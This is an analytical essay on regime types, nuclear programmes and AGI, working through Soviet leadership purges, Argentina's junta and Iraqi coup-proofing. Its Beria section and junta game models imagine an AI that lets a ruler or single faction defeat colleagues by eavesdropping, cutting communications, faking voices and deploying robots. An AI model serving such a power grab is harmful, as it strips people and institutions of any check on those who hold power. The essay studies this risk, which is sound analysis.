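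These odds partly reflect how long personalist regimes spent pursuing the bomb. By the first set of dates, Libya tried for 34 years without getting it, North Korea took 26 years and Iraq spent 14. All 74 of those years count as evidence that personalist regimes want nuclear weapons, though some may show only that such regimes are bad at making them. Way and Weeks therefore also modelled the chance that a country that had not yet started a programme would start one in a given year. In the first of these models, personalist regimes were about 2.5 times as likely as other governments to do so.

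This is the more relevant figure for a decision to pursue AGI, but it rests on only 15 or 17 programme starts. If regime type made no difference, chance would produce a gap that large in roughly 2% to 9% of cases, depending on the model. Reclassifying two or three countries could plausibly change the result. One-man rule is also not necessary for starting a programme, since the 17 include Britain, France, India, Israel and Australia, as well as Argentina and Brazil, which began theirs in 1978 under military rule.

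The leader's character may explain part of the pattern. Ellen Park studied 1,400 leaders in office between 1945 and 2000 and finds that attributes such as college major, social background and military experience influence decisions about nuclear weapons. Her finding does not necessarily contradict Way and Weeks. If personalist regimes tend to bring risk-takers to power, regime type could affect these decisions partly through the leader's character.

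Like the bomb, AGI could protect a ruler without strengthening his generals, which is the motive that matters most to Way and Weeks. But governments of every type have commercial reasons to want AI, and no treaty makes them outcasts for building it. Party officials who would hesitate over a secret weapons programme might readily approve a data centre. I expect regime types to differ less in acquiring AGI than in acquiring nuclear weapons, and more in what their rulers do with it.

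### Repression

In *Personalization of Power and Repression in Dictatorships* (2020), Erica Frantz, Andrea Kendall-Taylor, Joseph Wright and Xu Xu found that dictatorships become more repressive as power moves into the leader's hands. Yearly personalism scores like Wright's let them compare a regime with its own past. This avoids some of the problems of comparing countries such as Libya and Mexico, which differ in many ways besides who could constrain the ruler.

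Threats to a leader could still explain why personalisation and repression occur together. A leader who survives a coup attempt, for example, may purge his rivals and arrest more citizens. Repression could also lead to personalisation, if a ruler builds up a secret police to deal with protesters and later turns it on his colleagues.

How AGI would affect repression depends on why repression is linked to one-man rule. Repression may rise because nobody is left to tell the leader to stop. If so, an AGI that let a party leader rule without his party's consent would probably make his government more violent. Or a ruler surrounded by frightened officials may punish people widely because he doesn't know who his opponents are. Better information might then reduce the number of people he jails or kills while making opposition harder.

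That second outcome would be hard to detect in statistics. Measures of repression depend heavily on reports of killings, torture and political imprisonment, and a government that stops its opponents from organising has less need of any of these. Scores based on political institutions have a different weakness. Geddes and colleagues found that personalist and military regimes usually score as somewhat more democratic than dominant-party regimes on Polity, a widely used index of institutions such as elections and limits on the executive.

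### How far to trust the numbers

The data cover 280 regimes over 4,587 country-years, but the amount of independent evidence is closer to 280, because one year of Mexican party rule, for example, looked much like the next. Way and Weeks allow for this by modelling how long each country had gone without a nuclear weapons programme. Personalism still had a significant effect when they used only changes within countries, though this excluded every country whose nuclear status never changed.

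The studies' agreement is weaker support than it looks, because several of them use the same data. Weeks measures personalism using the answers Geddes collected. One of the eight questions in Weeks's draft with Way is whether country specialists saw the politburo, the party's top committee, as a rubber stamp for the leader. Specialists know what happened later, so a leader who started a disastrous war may look more unchecked to them than he did to his colleagues.

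Small differences in the rules also change how important cases are classified. Stalin and Mao count as personalist under the eight questions, whereas Geddes's typology places both in single-party regimes. Neither Nikita Khrushchev nor Jiang Zemin counts as personalist under either scheme. Way and Weeks do not class Iran as personalist even under Ayatollah Khomeini, though they acknowledge that many scholars would. Applying the results to China today requires first choosing a set of rules, and that choice determines whether the country falls in the group that rarely starts wars or the one that often does.

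Geddes and colleagues find that personalist regimes are the least likely to become democracies when they fall, and they suggest several possible reasons. The conditions that produced one-man rule may also prevent democracy, one-man rule may itself damage civil society and institutions, or its leaders may refuse to negotiate. Geddes and colleagues cannot distinguish between these explanations with their simple comparisons.

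Over the whole period since 1946, dominant-party regimes that fell were more likely to give way to another dictatorship than to democracy. Of those that fell after 1990, about two in three gave way to democracy. The end of the Cold War changed these odds without changing how regimes are classified, and AGI could plausibly change them at least as much.

China's regime is only one of the 280 regimes in the data, although it governed about a fifth of the world's people in 2010. The average for dominant-party regimes therefore mostly reflects much smaller and poorer states. The data also end in 2010, two years before Xi Jinping became party leader.

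## The Soviet party leadership: the arrest of Beria and the removal of Khrushchev

Two Soviet cases, eleven years apart, show how party officials get rid of a dangerous colleague, which statistics on how often leaders fall cannot show. In June 1953, during a meeting of the party's top committee, army officers arrested Lavrentii Beria, who ran both the political police and the atomic project. A special court condemned him, and he was dead by the end of the year. In October 1964, Nikita Khrushchev's colleagues forced him to retire, without violence.

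Beria never led the country, but his case matters for AGI because he controlled both the state's best means of watching people and its most powerful weapon.

### Beria's position after Stalin

As Stalin lay dying on 5 March 1953, the leadership divided up his posts. Georgii Malenkov became premier, with Beria as one of four first deputies. Beria also headed the Ministry of Internal Affairs (MVD), which controlled the political police, the Kremlin guards and its own troops, and he chaired the Special Committee, which ran the atomic project. Khrushchev had only a post in the party's central administration, and almost nobody expected him to win the struggle for power.

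These men sat on the Presidium, the new name for the Politburo. Under party rules, the Presidium answered to the Central Committee, a larger body of officials whose full meetings were called plenums.

Torigian (2022), in *Prestige, Manipulation, and Coercion*, used newly available documents and memoirs to study the struggles that followed. He finds that Beria's colleagues had few objections to his policies. Beria banned torture, reopened cases that Stalin's police had invented and wanted more local people in high posts in the non-Russian republics. Khrushchev himself took a similar position in a June memorandum on Latvia.

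Beria's colleagues objected to where he got his information. When he proposed changes in Lithuania, he used the MVD's count of 270,000 people arrested, killed or exiled there since 1944, a tenth of the population. Through the MVD, he could investigate a party boss's record without asking the party.

Beria could also investigate his colleagues. Khrushchev had run Ukraine during mass repression, and Beria had arrested a former investigator who could make accusations against Khrushchev and Malenkov. After Beria's fall, the defence minister, Nikolai Bulganin, claimed that the Presidium had confiscated recordings of himself and four other leaders. Beria denied ordering the eavesdropping. Malenkov and Khrushchev had been afraid to talk at Malenkov's home, but later learned that nobody had been listening there.

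### Why the plotters needed army officers

Nobody knows for certain who first suggested arresting Beria, because the plotters' accounts contradict each other. Khrushchev claimed that he sounded out his colleagues one by one, but told Kliment Voroshilov nothing because Voroshilov opened the conversation by loudly praising Beria. According to Khrushchev, Lazar Kaganovich asked who else was in favour and agreed when he heard that there was a majority. Kaganovich denied asking, and said he had wanted Beria weakened but not removed. Malenkov's former assistant said instead that Khrushchev and Bulganin were Beria's accomplices and that Malenkov made them help with the arrest.

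A vote to dismiss Beria would not have been enough because, as Khrushchev explains in Time's *Khrushchev*, the Presidium's bodyguards obeyed Beria, who could have told them to arrest everyone else. The plotters turned to the army, which had its own weapons and commanders, and where many officers hated the police for purging the armed forces under Stalin. Even so, the first marshal they approached refused. General Kirill Moskalenko, the air-defence commander, agreed, and ten other generals and marshals joined him, including Georgii Zhukov, who believed that Beria had once tried to have him arrested.

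Officers normally had to hand in their weapons at the Kremlin, so Bulganin arranged for these men to bring theirs inside. The commander of the Moscow military region, Pavel Artemev, supported Beria. Zhukov suggested a large exercise in Kalinin that Artemev would have to attend, and Moskalenko took over his command while he was away.

On 26 June, the officers waited in a room next to the meeting until Malenkov pressed a hidden button. When they came in, several Presidium members jumped up, and Zhukov thought that some of them suspected a military coup. No transcript of the meeting has come to light. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that the Presidium held no formal vote, but told an adviser that everyone had raised a hand. Malenkov's draft speech proposed only removing Beria as deputy premier and putting him in charge of the oil industry, not arresting him.

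The officers then had to get Beria out of a building that his own men guarded. They held him in a lounge, where he tried to signal to the guards. Around midnight, thirty armed officers replaced the guards, and the officers drove him away in a military vehicle. He ended up in a bunker under the headquarters of the Moscow military region, unable to contact his ministry. Moskalenko stationed two tank divisions in the capital, and troops surrounded the MVD's buildings. The political police did not fight for their minister. Malenkov later admitted that without the officers the plotters had been "without power or means".

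### Record and accusation at the July plenum

The Central Committee met on 2 July while Beria was held in a bunker. Party rules gave every member the right to be present when a party body judged his conduct, but Beria's colleagues kept him away. Historians writing for the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, stress that the transcripts of Central Committee plenums are generally theatrical. Presidium members mostly planned the proceedings and took the leading roles, and between 1953 and 1957 they often arrived with competing plans. The speeches at the July plenum are therefore much better evidence of what the leaders wanted the committee to believe than of what Beria had done.

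In the *Transcript of the CPSU CC Plenum Meetings Regarding Beria's Views* (1953), Malenkov, Khrushchev and Molotov accuse Beria of wanting to abandon socialism in East Germany and accept a united capitalist state. In January 1955, when Khrushchev was turning on Malenkov, he told another plenum that Malenkov had sided entirely with Beria on Germany (*Central Committee Plenum of the CPSU Ninth Session, Morning*, 1955, Wilson Center). Beria told his interrogators that he had shared the Presidium's position, and Soviet documents released since then suggest that his views on Germany were quite close to Molotov's.

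Some of the accusations were meant only to disgust the audience. In the minutes extracted in Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Beria is Condemned* (1953), the party official Nikolai Shatalin reads out a list of women's underwear found in Beria's office. In the same speech, he makes the more serious complaint that Beria appointed and dismissed people without the Central Committee's permission.

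Beria (1953) admits something similar in *Letter from Beria to Malenkov, 1 July 1953*, which he wrote from his cell. He says he insisted, against Malenkov's advice, on sending out MVD memoranda alongside the Central Committee's decisions, and he accepts that this made his ministry appear to be correcting the party. He also apologises for being rude to Khrushchev and Bulganin, but he does not confess to a plot. He was pleading for his life and had good reason to confess only to small faults, but he and his accusers agree about the memoranda.

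Malenkov also told the plenum that Beria had ordered preparations for the first hydrogen bomb test on his own authority. *Prestige, Manipulation and Coercion* cites similar accounts from two people who worked on the nuclear programme. The physicist Andrei Sakharov wrote in his memoirs that Beria's circle had kept information about thermonuclear weapons from Malenkov. Vasilii Makhnev, a nuclear specialist, listed other decisions that he said Beria had taken without the knowledge of the Central Committee or the government, including tests of the R-5 rocket. Makhnev had good reason to distance himself from his fallen boss, a motive Sakharov did not have when he wrote long afterwards.

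The leadership cannot have been entirely ignorant, though. Bulganin mentioned at the plenum that he sat on the Special Committee, and Malenkov had been one of its original members in 1945. The charge is believable as a complaint that Beria monopolised decisions about the bomb, but it does not show that he meant to use the bomb against his colleagues. The historian David Holloway does report that some people feared he might. Torigian found no reliable evidence that Beria was planning any coup. Molotov later called the claim foolishness, but said he and the others had believed it at the time.

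The hydrogen bomb test went ahead on 12 August, less than seven weeks after Beria's arrest. His colleagues had taken over the project intact, and its scientists went on working for them.

### October 1964

Khrushchev survived an earlier attempt to remove him in 1957. Molotov, Kaganovich and their allies turned the Presidium against him, but Zhukov, by then defence minister, refused to accept its decision. He demanded a plenum of the Central Committee and sent military planes to bring its members to Moscow. The committee sided with Khrushchev.

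By 1964, Khrushchev was regularly humiliating his colleagues. At a meeting that August, he told an official to stick a memorandum in the nose of Dmitrii Polianskii, a deputy premier, who protested that he was a human being. Anastas Mikoian, another Presidium member, thought Khrushchev brought about his own fall by promising to propose younger members for the Presidium after his holiday. When the Ukrainian party leader suggested holding a meeting to discuss the problem, Leonid Brezhnev answered that whoever spoke first would be the first to go. When Brezhnev later heard that Khrushchev might know about the plot, he burst into tears and said Khrushchev would shoot them all.

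The plotters avoided repeating the mistake of 1957. *Khrushchev Voted Out by Reds Secretly*, a press report from the time, says that most of the Central Committee's 170 members were already in Moscow when the Presidium voted against Khrushchev, so he could not appeal to them against its decision. The Committee of State Security (KGB), which had replaced the old political police in 1954, also played a decisive part. With no armed force on his side, Khrushchev gave in. Losing was also safer than under Stalin. Molotov, whom Khrushchev had defeated in 1957, was still writing letters to the Central Committee in the mid-1960s.

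There is little evidence that Khrushchev's colleagues dismissed him for the missile gamble in Cuba. If they had, the case would support Weeks's explanation of why party regimes start fewer conflicts, which is that insiders can punish a leader for a failed venture. Two months after his removal, the CIA (1964) knew only fragments of the charges. One of the lists it found most plausible came from Boris Ponomarev, a senior party official, who had briefed Austrian communists. The first of the list's three main points was that Khrushchev had turned the dispute with China into a personal quarrel. Polianskii reportedly drafted a long indictment that did attack the Cuban venture, but it is unclear how much of it his colleagues heard.

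The timing is a stronger reason to doubt that the missile crisis led to Khrushchev's removal. The crisis took place in October 1962, and his colleagues put up with him for two more years. Torigian concludes that only fear for their careers persuaded them to take the risk of removing him. Cuba probably added to their grievances but did not make them act.

### Why factions share office

Geddes explains the cohesion of ruling parties with a game between two factions, the leader's and a rival's. Each can be in or out of office. The table gives illustrative payoffs, first for the rival faction and then for the leader's.

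| | Leader's faction in office | Leader's faction out of office |
|---|---|---|
| **Rival faction in office** | 8, 10 | 5, 1 |
| **Rival faction out of office** | 3, 9 | 0, 0 |

Both factions do best when both hold office, which gives the leader's faction 10 and the rival faction 8. If the rival faction loses its posts while the party stays in power, it still gets 3, because it likes some of the party's policies and its connections remain useful. If it splits from the party and holds office in opposition after the party has lost power, it gets 5. The leader's faction gets 9 by ruling alone, so it has a reason to keep its rivals in office.

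Geddes compares this to a stag hunt, in which the deer escapes if any hunter leaves the circle. In the standard version, a hunter who expects the others to leave should leave too. Under the payoffs Geddes assigns, each faction is better off in office whatever the other does, so the party has an even stronger reason to stay together.

But the leader's faction loses only one point by excluding its rivals, so even a small risk of being thrown out could make exclusion the better choice. If a rival who stays in office has a probability p of throwing the others out, leaving them with 3 instead of 10, sharing is worth 10 − 7p, which is less than 9 when p is above one in seven. If losing meant death, worth 0, the threshold would be one in ten. This extension is not in Geddes's article, but it fits 1953. Beria's colleagues had lived through Stalin's purges and did not need to be sure that he would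 strike. In 1964, the threat came from the leader, whose plans for a younger Presidium could have cut his colleagues' payoff from 8 to 3.

Geddes adds that most ordinary party officials stay out of leadership struggles and wait to see who wins. This helps explain why the regime survived both removals with so little disruption.

### Torigian's objection

Torigian thinks that political scientists overrate the importance of ruling parties' rules and bargains. He tests the idea that a leader wins by offering the best policies or rewards to a fixed group of voters, and that the army and police then simply enforce the result. He attributes much of this view to selectorate theory. He argues instead that prestige and compromising material matter more than policy, that contenders manipulate which body makes the decision, and that those with guns influence the outcome.

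Beria courted his colleagues and introduced popular reforms, but both made them more suspicious. The colleagues who plotted his arrest broke the party's ban on factions and took a decision that belonged to the Central Committee, whose members could be expelled only by a two-thirds vote. Khrushchev's survival in 1957 and his fall in 1964 both depended on whether he could get the Central Committee to overrule the Presidium. Torigian finds a similar pattern in China, where Deng Xiaoping displaced Mao's chosen successor. *'You Don't Know Khrushchev Well'* (Torigian 2022) presents Khrushchev's removal as another challenge to recent scholarship on authoritarian politics.

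Torigian accepts that rules had some influence. The plotters of 1953 worked hard to persuade the Central Committee that they had behaved properly, and at first they described Beria as "detained" rather than arrested. Zhukov acted only when politicians with recognised offices invited him. Another scholar, Brian Taylor, argues that the officers had every reason to regard the order as legitimate. Torigian replies that one marshal refused the order and that Moskalenko was plainly uneasy, since he would not interrogate Beria alongside two police officials unless two more senior officers were present. Moskalenko would probably not have taken the same order from someone outside the leadership, however, so Taylor's point still has some force.

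Geddes's game explains why a party holds together and Torigian's evidence explains who wins inside it, so they are partly answering different questions. They differ more on what restrains a party leader. If the shared interest in holding office restrains him, an AGI need not change much. If his colleagues' ability to call on soldiers and guards restrains him, he could escape their control by replacing the soldiers and guards with machines, even if the party's committees went on meeting.

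### The arrest against an AI loyal to Beria

Guards, investigators and MVD troops carried out Beria's police orders, and scientists and engineers carried out his orders on the atomic project. The refusals to obey him came from the army. The Central Committee had the formal power to remove Beria, but it took a few Presidium members and a group of armed officers to do it. Removing Khrushchev likewise took the Presidium, a Central Committee prepared in advance, and the KGB.

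Suppose that in 1953 the Kremlin's guards and the leaders' telephones had answered to an AI that Beria controlled.

| Step in 1953 | Would it still work? |
|---|---|
| Recruiting colleagues in private | Probably not, if they spoke within reach of a microphone |
| Sending Artemev to an exercise | Perhaps, though the AI might connect it with other signs of a plot |
| Bringing armed officers into the Kremlin | No, unless Beria had allowed exceptions to the weapons rule |
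| Seizing Beria in the meeting | Yes, if armed officers were already in the room |
| Holding him until midnight | No, because the AI would notice at once that he was missing |
| Bringing tanks into Moscow | Yes, unless the AI also controlled the army's communications |

The plotters feared eavesdropping but could still talk to each other, because human listeners could not follow every conversation. An AI could listen to every conversation at once, so with one in place Beria's arrest would most likely have failed at the start.

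Communications also affect whether soldiers think a plot will succeed. Geddes describes the attempted coup in Spain in 1981, when King Juan Carlos telephoned senior commanders to say he would resist. She thinks the coup might well have worked if the plotters had cut him off from the telephone and television. In Moscow, an AI controlled by Beria could have cut the plotters' communications, or imitated their voices and called off the tanks.

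If the officers had somehow reached Beria, the outcome would have depended on how the AI took orders. If it acted only on his live instructions, he could not have used it from the bunker, and his captors might have forced him to hand it over. But it would have been far more dangerous to them if it had standing orders to rescue him. Human guards might still have hesitated to fight the army, as the political police did, but fear of civil war would not have stopped armed robots.

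Beria's colleagues would also have had more reason to act before the system worked. They moved against him less than four months after Stalin's death, mainly because they feared his police. Afterwards they cut his ministry's staff, made an army officer one of its deputy ministers and, in 1954, put the political police under a committee that reported to the party. Ten years later, that committee helped party leaders remove Khrushchev.

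## Argentina's junta, 1976–1983

The commanders of Argentina's army, navy and air force seized power on 24 March 1976. Their government, which they called the National Reorganisation Process, lasted until December 1983. Before the coup, they tried to write rules that would stop any of them from ruling alone. Each commander already had his own armed force, whereas the Soviet plotters of 1953 had to borrow one to remove a dangerous colleague.

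The officers who took power in 1976 had in mind the recent failure of General Juan Carlos Onganía, whom a junta had made president in 1966 and left to govern. Canelo (2012) argues in *Los efectos del poder tripartito* that this taught officers how damaging a president who stood above the junta could be.

### The bargain before the coup

General Jorge Videla, Admiral Emilio Massera and Brigadier Orlando Agosti began planning in late 1975. *The Inner Workings of Dictatorship* (Gugliotta, 1986), a journalist's account that draws on former officials, reports that they wanted to limit rivalry between the services and prevent any officer from becoming a popular leader. The three commanders would form the junta, hold supreme power and choose a president, the "fourth man", who would have only the powers they gave him.

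Under the rules Canelo describes, a commander could sit on the junta for at most three years. The junta decided most questions by majority but needed a unanimous vote to appoint or remove a president, who had to be a retired officer and could not sit on the junta. Nine officers, three from each service, examined draft laws. The services also divided the ministries and provinces among themselves.

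| | Share of military personnel | Ministries in 1976 | Provinces and territories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army | 63% | Interior, Labour | 12 |
| Navy | 25% | Foreign Affairs, Social Welfare | 5, and Tierra del Fuego |
| Air force | 12% | Defence, Justice | 5, and the city of Buenos Aires |
| Civilians | – | Economy, Education | – |

The army had more than a third of the power because it also held the presidency throughout. But each service placed a delegate in every ministry, so all three could see what the others were doing.

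These arrangements were slow. A proposal for the junta went to each commander's advisers, then to a joint team that tried to reconcile the three positions, and then back to the commanders' own staffs before the junta discussed it. Bills on trade unions and political parties waited for months or years. In the foreign ministry, the navy handled policy, the army handled personnel and the air force handled trade talks. Videla could still appoint ambassadors, but his ambassador in Washington resigned within months, after a clash with the ministry.

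In September 1976, Videla's government created a ministry of planning to coordinate its work, under a hard-line general, Ramón Díaz Bessone. Other officials objected that the ministry would intrude on their responsibilities, and the planning law stalled. Díaz Bessone resigned at the end of 1977, and ten months later the government reduced his ministry to a secretariat. Geddes writes that the regime's institutions "all but immobilized decision making at various times".

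### How presidents tried to escape it

The navy wanted General Roberto Viola, Videla's chief of staff, to retire and become president as the first "fourth man". The army refused, and Videla became president while remaining army commander and a member of the junta. The other services accepted this as a temporary exception. A CIA report (1977) describes a vigorous debate that year over separating the posts, in which Videla denied that he would give up either.

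Videla's advisers drafted a plan that would have kept him in office for eight years. According to Gugliotta, it failed because Massera and Viola both hoped to be president and the army's hard-liners disliked Videla's wish to bring civilians into government. When his exceptional period ran out in 1978, the navy would accept any president except Videla, while the army insisted on him. The commanders passed the decision to a meeting of 22 senior officers, who argued, adjourned and finally gave him three more years, but he had to leave both the army command and the junta.

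Viola succeeded Videla as president in 1981. The junta had chosen him by two votes to one, over the navy's objections, although its rules required unanimity. He had retired from the army more than a year earlier, leaving the command to General Leopoldo Galtieri, whom he considered loyal. Galtieri forced Viola's favourite generals to retire and forbade him to lobby the others. As president, Viola enlarged the cabinet from eight ministries to 13 and gave seven of them to civilians, but he commanded no troops. In December 1981 the junta dismissed him and installed Galtieri, who kept his army command and his seat on the junta.

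The bargain achieved its main purpose, since no Argentine officer took personal control of the state as Pinochet did in Chile. The written rules were only part of the reason, because the army set them aside whenever it cared enough. Videla and Viola also faced rivals who commanded troops of their own, and the limit on a commander's term regularly put a new man in charge of the army.

### Geddes's officers' game

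Geddes uses a game between two factions of officers to explain why military regimes split. The majority would rather stay in barracks, and the minority would rather govern. Each cell gives the majority's payoff first and the minority's second.

| | Minority intervenes | Minority stays in barracks |
|---|---|---|
| **Majority intervenes** | 4, 5 | 0, −10 |
| **Majority stays in barracks** | 3, −20 | 5, 4 |

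A minority that attempts a coup alone gets −20, because its members face dismissal, prison or execution. If the majority seizes power against the minority's wishes, the losers get −10 and the winners get 0, because they now run a divided army. Game theorists call this a Battle of the Sexes, after a couple who disagree about whether to see a film or an opera but would rather go together than alone. Acting together is stable whether the factions are in government or out of it, because neither gains by moving on its own.

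The payoffs also imply how confident each side must be that the other will cooperate, which Geddes does not calculate. If the majority thinks the minority will take part in government with probability q, governing is worth 4q to it and staying in barracks is worth 3q + 5(1 − q). It prefers to govern only when q is above five in six. The minority prefers to govern when the majority is more than about 62% likely to cooperate. A modest doubt about the other faction is therefore enough to send the majority back to barracks. In the game for ruling parties, each faction prefers office whatever the other does.

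This may be why military regimes give up under less pressure than others. Geddes found that income per head grew by 0.4% on average in the year before a military regime fell, but dropped by about 4% in the year before a single-party regime fell. Outgoing officers rarely try to stay on as politicians. Geddes and colleagues report that members of military regimes stood in only 19% of the elections that ended their rule, compared with 83% for dominant-party regimes.

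Two episodes fit the game fairly well. In September 1979, General Luciano Menéndez, commander of the army corps in Córdoba, rebelled against Viola, then army commander. Other units did not join him, and he surrendered without a fight and lost his command. In June 1982, after defeat in the Falklands, the army insisted on General Reynaldo Bignone as president. The navy and air force, which had both suggested a civilian, withdrew from the government. The army governed without them, but it promised from the start to hand over power by early 1984.

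The same game gives little reason to expect officers to stop a colleague from taking too much power, because those who value unity above everything may tolerate a good deal to preserve it. Geddes writes that most officers will go along with a leader who concentrates power, or with a rival who ousts him, as long as the army does not split into openly competing factions.

### The disappearances

After the coup, soldiers and police abducted people they considered subversive, held them in secret camps, and tortured and killed many of them. Gugliotta reports nearly 9,000 documented disappearances and more than 300 camps. Human rights organisations estimate that there were up to 30,000 victims.

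The armed services organised the abductions through their ordinary commands, dividing the country into zones and subzones that followed the army corps' territories. The army had the main responsibility, with support from navy and air force units. The navy also ran its own camp at its mechanics' school in Buenos Aires. Using regular units this way was unusual. According to Geddes and colleagues, military rulers mostly leave repression to specialised agencies because they doubt that regular soldiers will fire on fellow citizens. Chile's junta eventually did this, but Argentina's spread the work across many units and officers.

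Spreading the work seems to have given more officers a stake in the crimes, though it could instead have given more of them a chance to refuse. It also removed the need for anyone at the top to approve each crime. The commanders later testified that they had never discussed the repression in depth at their weekly meetings, and that the services had no system for sharing intelligence. They had a strong motive to say this, since they were on trial for mass murder. But the judges who convicted five of them in 1985 also treated each commander as responsible for his own service, and did not hold the junta liable as a body. Videla and Massera received life sentences, while Agosti received four and a half years.

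Gugliotta concludes that the military's factions were fighting over power and over when to let civilians back into government. Foreigners and many Argentines saw a struggle between moderates and hard-liners over how brutal the campaign should be, but one of Videla's aides told Gugliotta, "In the struggle against subversion they were all hardliners." General Carlos Suárez Mason, who commanded the army corps in Buenos Aires, undermined Videla politically while directing some of the worst violence. Videla avoided interfering in his corps commanders' affairs because he needed their support.

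Rivalry between the services also added victims. Videla's ambassador to Venezuela, Héctor Hidalgo Solá, disappeared in 1977 during a dispute over control of foreign policy, and the diplomat Elena Holmberg was murdered in 1978 after she fell out with the navy. Members of the junta could not be sure of protecting even their own officials from the other services.

A study by Christian Davenport, which Geddes and colleagues summarise, suggests that Argentina was not a complete exception. Military regimes restricted civil liberties less than personalist ones did, but they killed, tortured and imprisoned people about as much as other autocracies, except for dominant-party regimes, which did so less.

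### The invasion of the Falklands

Argentina had long claimed the Falkland Islands, a British territory in the South Atlantic. Admiral Jorge Anaya, the navy's commander, was the strongest advocate of taking them, and his support had helped Galtieri become president. Many accounts link that support to Anaya's wish to take the islands, though the terms of any understanding between the two men are uncertain.

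In January 1982, the junta had a few officers plan a landing on the Falkland Islands for later in the year. In March, it brought the date forward because of a dispute over Argentine scrap-metal workers on the British island of South Georgia, and troops landed on 2 April. The commanders kept the plan from most of their ministers. Basilio Lami Dozo, the air force commander, was by most accounts more hesitant than the other two, but he did not block the plan.

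Collective rule had produced a different result in December 1978, when the junta called off an invasion of islands that Argentina disputed with Chile and accepted the Pope's mediation. Videla was then president and Viola commanded the army, and both preferred a settlement. By 1982, Galtieri held both posts, so there was no separate president to restrain the army's leader. This explains only part of the difference, because the navy was pressing for war in 1978 as well.

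Once the troops had landed, the junta's need for agreement became an obstacle to peace. Alexander Haig, the American secretary of state, tried to mediate and found that Galtieri could not settle anything alone, because the other commanders and the senior generals might reject a deal. Before April, any commander who opposed the invasion could have argued for leaving things as they were, but afterwards those who wanted to withdraw had to persuade the others. Cheering crowds in Buenos Aires made that harder.

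The services then fought largely separate wars. When a British submarine sank the cruiser *General Belgrano*, the navy kept its main ships near the coast, while the air force and the navy's own pilots continued the attacks at sea. Argentina surrendered on 14 June, and within days Galtieri's generals had forced him out. The risk of punishment had not prevented a war that killed about 900 people. This fits Weeks's account of juntas as able to punish a leader but quick to use force.

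### The secret enrichment plant

Argentina's atomic energy commission reported to the president, but naval officers had run it almost without a break since the early 1950s. Vice Admiral Carlos Castro Madero headed it throughout the dictatorship. In 1978, the commission began secretly building a uranium enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu, in Patagonia, with a company owned by the province of Río Negro. Enrichment raises the proportion of the uranium isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and can produce reactor fuel or, if taken far enough, material for bombs.

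The commission had a civilian reason for the enrichment plant, because the United States was restricting supplies of enriched uranium. The navy was also interested in nuclear-powered submarines. Way and Weeks date the start of an Argentine weapons programme to 1978, but no order to build a bomb is known, and historians disagree about the plant's purpose. The plant was not under international inspection, which left Argentina the option of using it to make a bomb.

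Castro Madero announced the plant on 18 November 1983, less than three weeks after the Radical politician Raúl Alfonsín won a free election. For five years, hardly anyone outside the programme had known of it. As far as the public record shows, the armed services, which fought over ambassadors and welfare budgets, left this project alone. It was technical, it lay in the navy's established territory, and it did not obviously help Massera or his successors to win the presidency.

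Alfonsín took office on 10 December and put a civilian in charge of the commission, and the navy did not resist. The programme passed intact to new leaders, as the Soviet hydrogen bomb programme had after Beria's arrest. The plant never came close to its planned output, so the Argentine case does not show whether officers would have given up a working bomb as easily.

### Who could order, refuse and remove

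| | Disappearances | Falklands landing | Enrichment plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could order it? | Each service's chief and his regional commanders | The junta | The president, in practice through a navy-run commission |
| Who had to carry it out? | Officers and men in many units, and the police | All three services | Scientists, engineers and builders |
| Who could refuse? | Any officer at his own risk, but few did | A commander, before the landing | The scientists, by leaving |
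| Who could remove the person giving the order? | His superiors in the same service | His own generals, as Galtieri learned | The president |

The officers watched each other closely in negotiations over who would hold office. Abducted civilians had no part in those negotiations, and no commander would have gained a ministry by protecting them. An officer who objected to the camps also had to challenge his own chain of command, because the other services had no authority over it.

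### Dividing one AGI

The three services could divide the ministries because each ministry had its own buildings, staff and subject. A single AGI would help with all of those subjects, so it would have no separate part for foreign affairs or labour that one service could take.

The three services could each run a copy of the AGI instead of sharing one. Copying the weights is easy, so they would then argue over chips and electricity. Equal shares would suit the air force, which had 12% of the personnel but could get a third of the computing power. The army, whose advantage was its number of men, would lose most and would probably demand a larger share. Each service would also have a powerful means of spying on the other two, with nobody above them to stop it. The services shared no intelligence, and officials died in their feuds, so separate copies might well have made those feuds deadlier.

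Separate copies of an AGI, one for each service, could repeat the pattern of the disappearances. Each service could use its copy to select and track suspects in its own zone while the junta discussed the next presidency. Refusals were already rare, and even fewer officers would be in a position to refuse.

One service could instead run the system while the others sent delegates, as they did in the ministries. Delegates could read a minister's letters, but they would need their own technical staff to know what an AGI was doing. The atomic commission is a discouraging precedent, because the navy dominated the expertise there and the secret lasted five years.

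In the officers' game, the majority gets 0 for governing without the minority because the army is then divided. An AGI that could do much of the absent officers' work might raise that payoff. If the payoff rose to 4, the majority would stay in government if it thought the minority was at least 50% likely to cooperate, compared with 83% without the AGI. If the payoff rose above 5, the majority would stay whatever the minority did, and the minority would do better to join than to resist. A split in the army would then no longer send the officers back to barracks, as it usually does.

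AGI could also benefit a minority. If it let one service carry out a coup alone, and raised that service's payoff from −20 to more than 4, the service would always prefer to act. The majority would then go along, because it gets 4 for joining and 3 for standing aside. Each service would therefore have reason to strike before a rival's system was ready, and the months just before a system worked could be the most dangerous.

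A shared system that required all three services' consent would reduce that danger if none of them could get around it. Argentina's junta had a unanimity rule, but nothing prevented the army from breaking it. When the army wanted Bignone as president, it ignored the other two services, and in September 1982 it published a new statute that let its commander appoint and dismiss presidents by himself.

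## One-man rule and weapons programmes in Iraq and North Korea

Argentina's commanders could check each other because each had his own armed force. Saddam Hussein in Iraq and the Kim family in North Korea let nobody around them command one independently. Both governments spent many years trying to build nuclear weapons. The Gulf War of 1991 ended Iraq's programme before it had produced a weapon. North Korea tested its first in 2006, and *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine* (Han, 2026) gives an estimate of 60 to 100 weapons for July 2026.

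### Coup-proofing in Iraq

Coup-proofing means making a coup harder through measures such as rival armed forces, purges and promotion for loyalty. Saddam carried out a purge in July 1979, days after he became president. At a filmed meeting, an official read out the names of alleged plotters and guards led them from the hall one by one. Saddam had 22 people shot and made other senior party members join the firing squads.

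Saddam Hussein relied on forces that watched each other. The Republican Guard protected him against the regular army, the ruling Ba'ath Party had its own militia, and four main security agencies reported to him separately. Relatives from around his home town, Tikrit, held the most sensitive posts. Hussein Kamel, a cousin who married Saddam's eldest daughter, rose from the presidential bodyguard to run the agency that watched the others, and later ran the arms industry as well.

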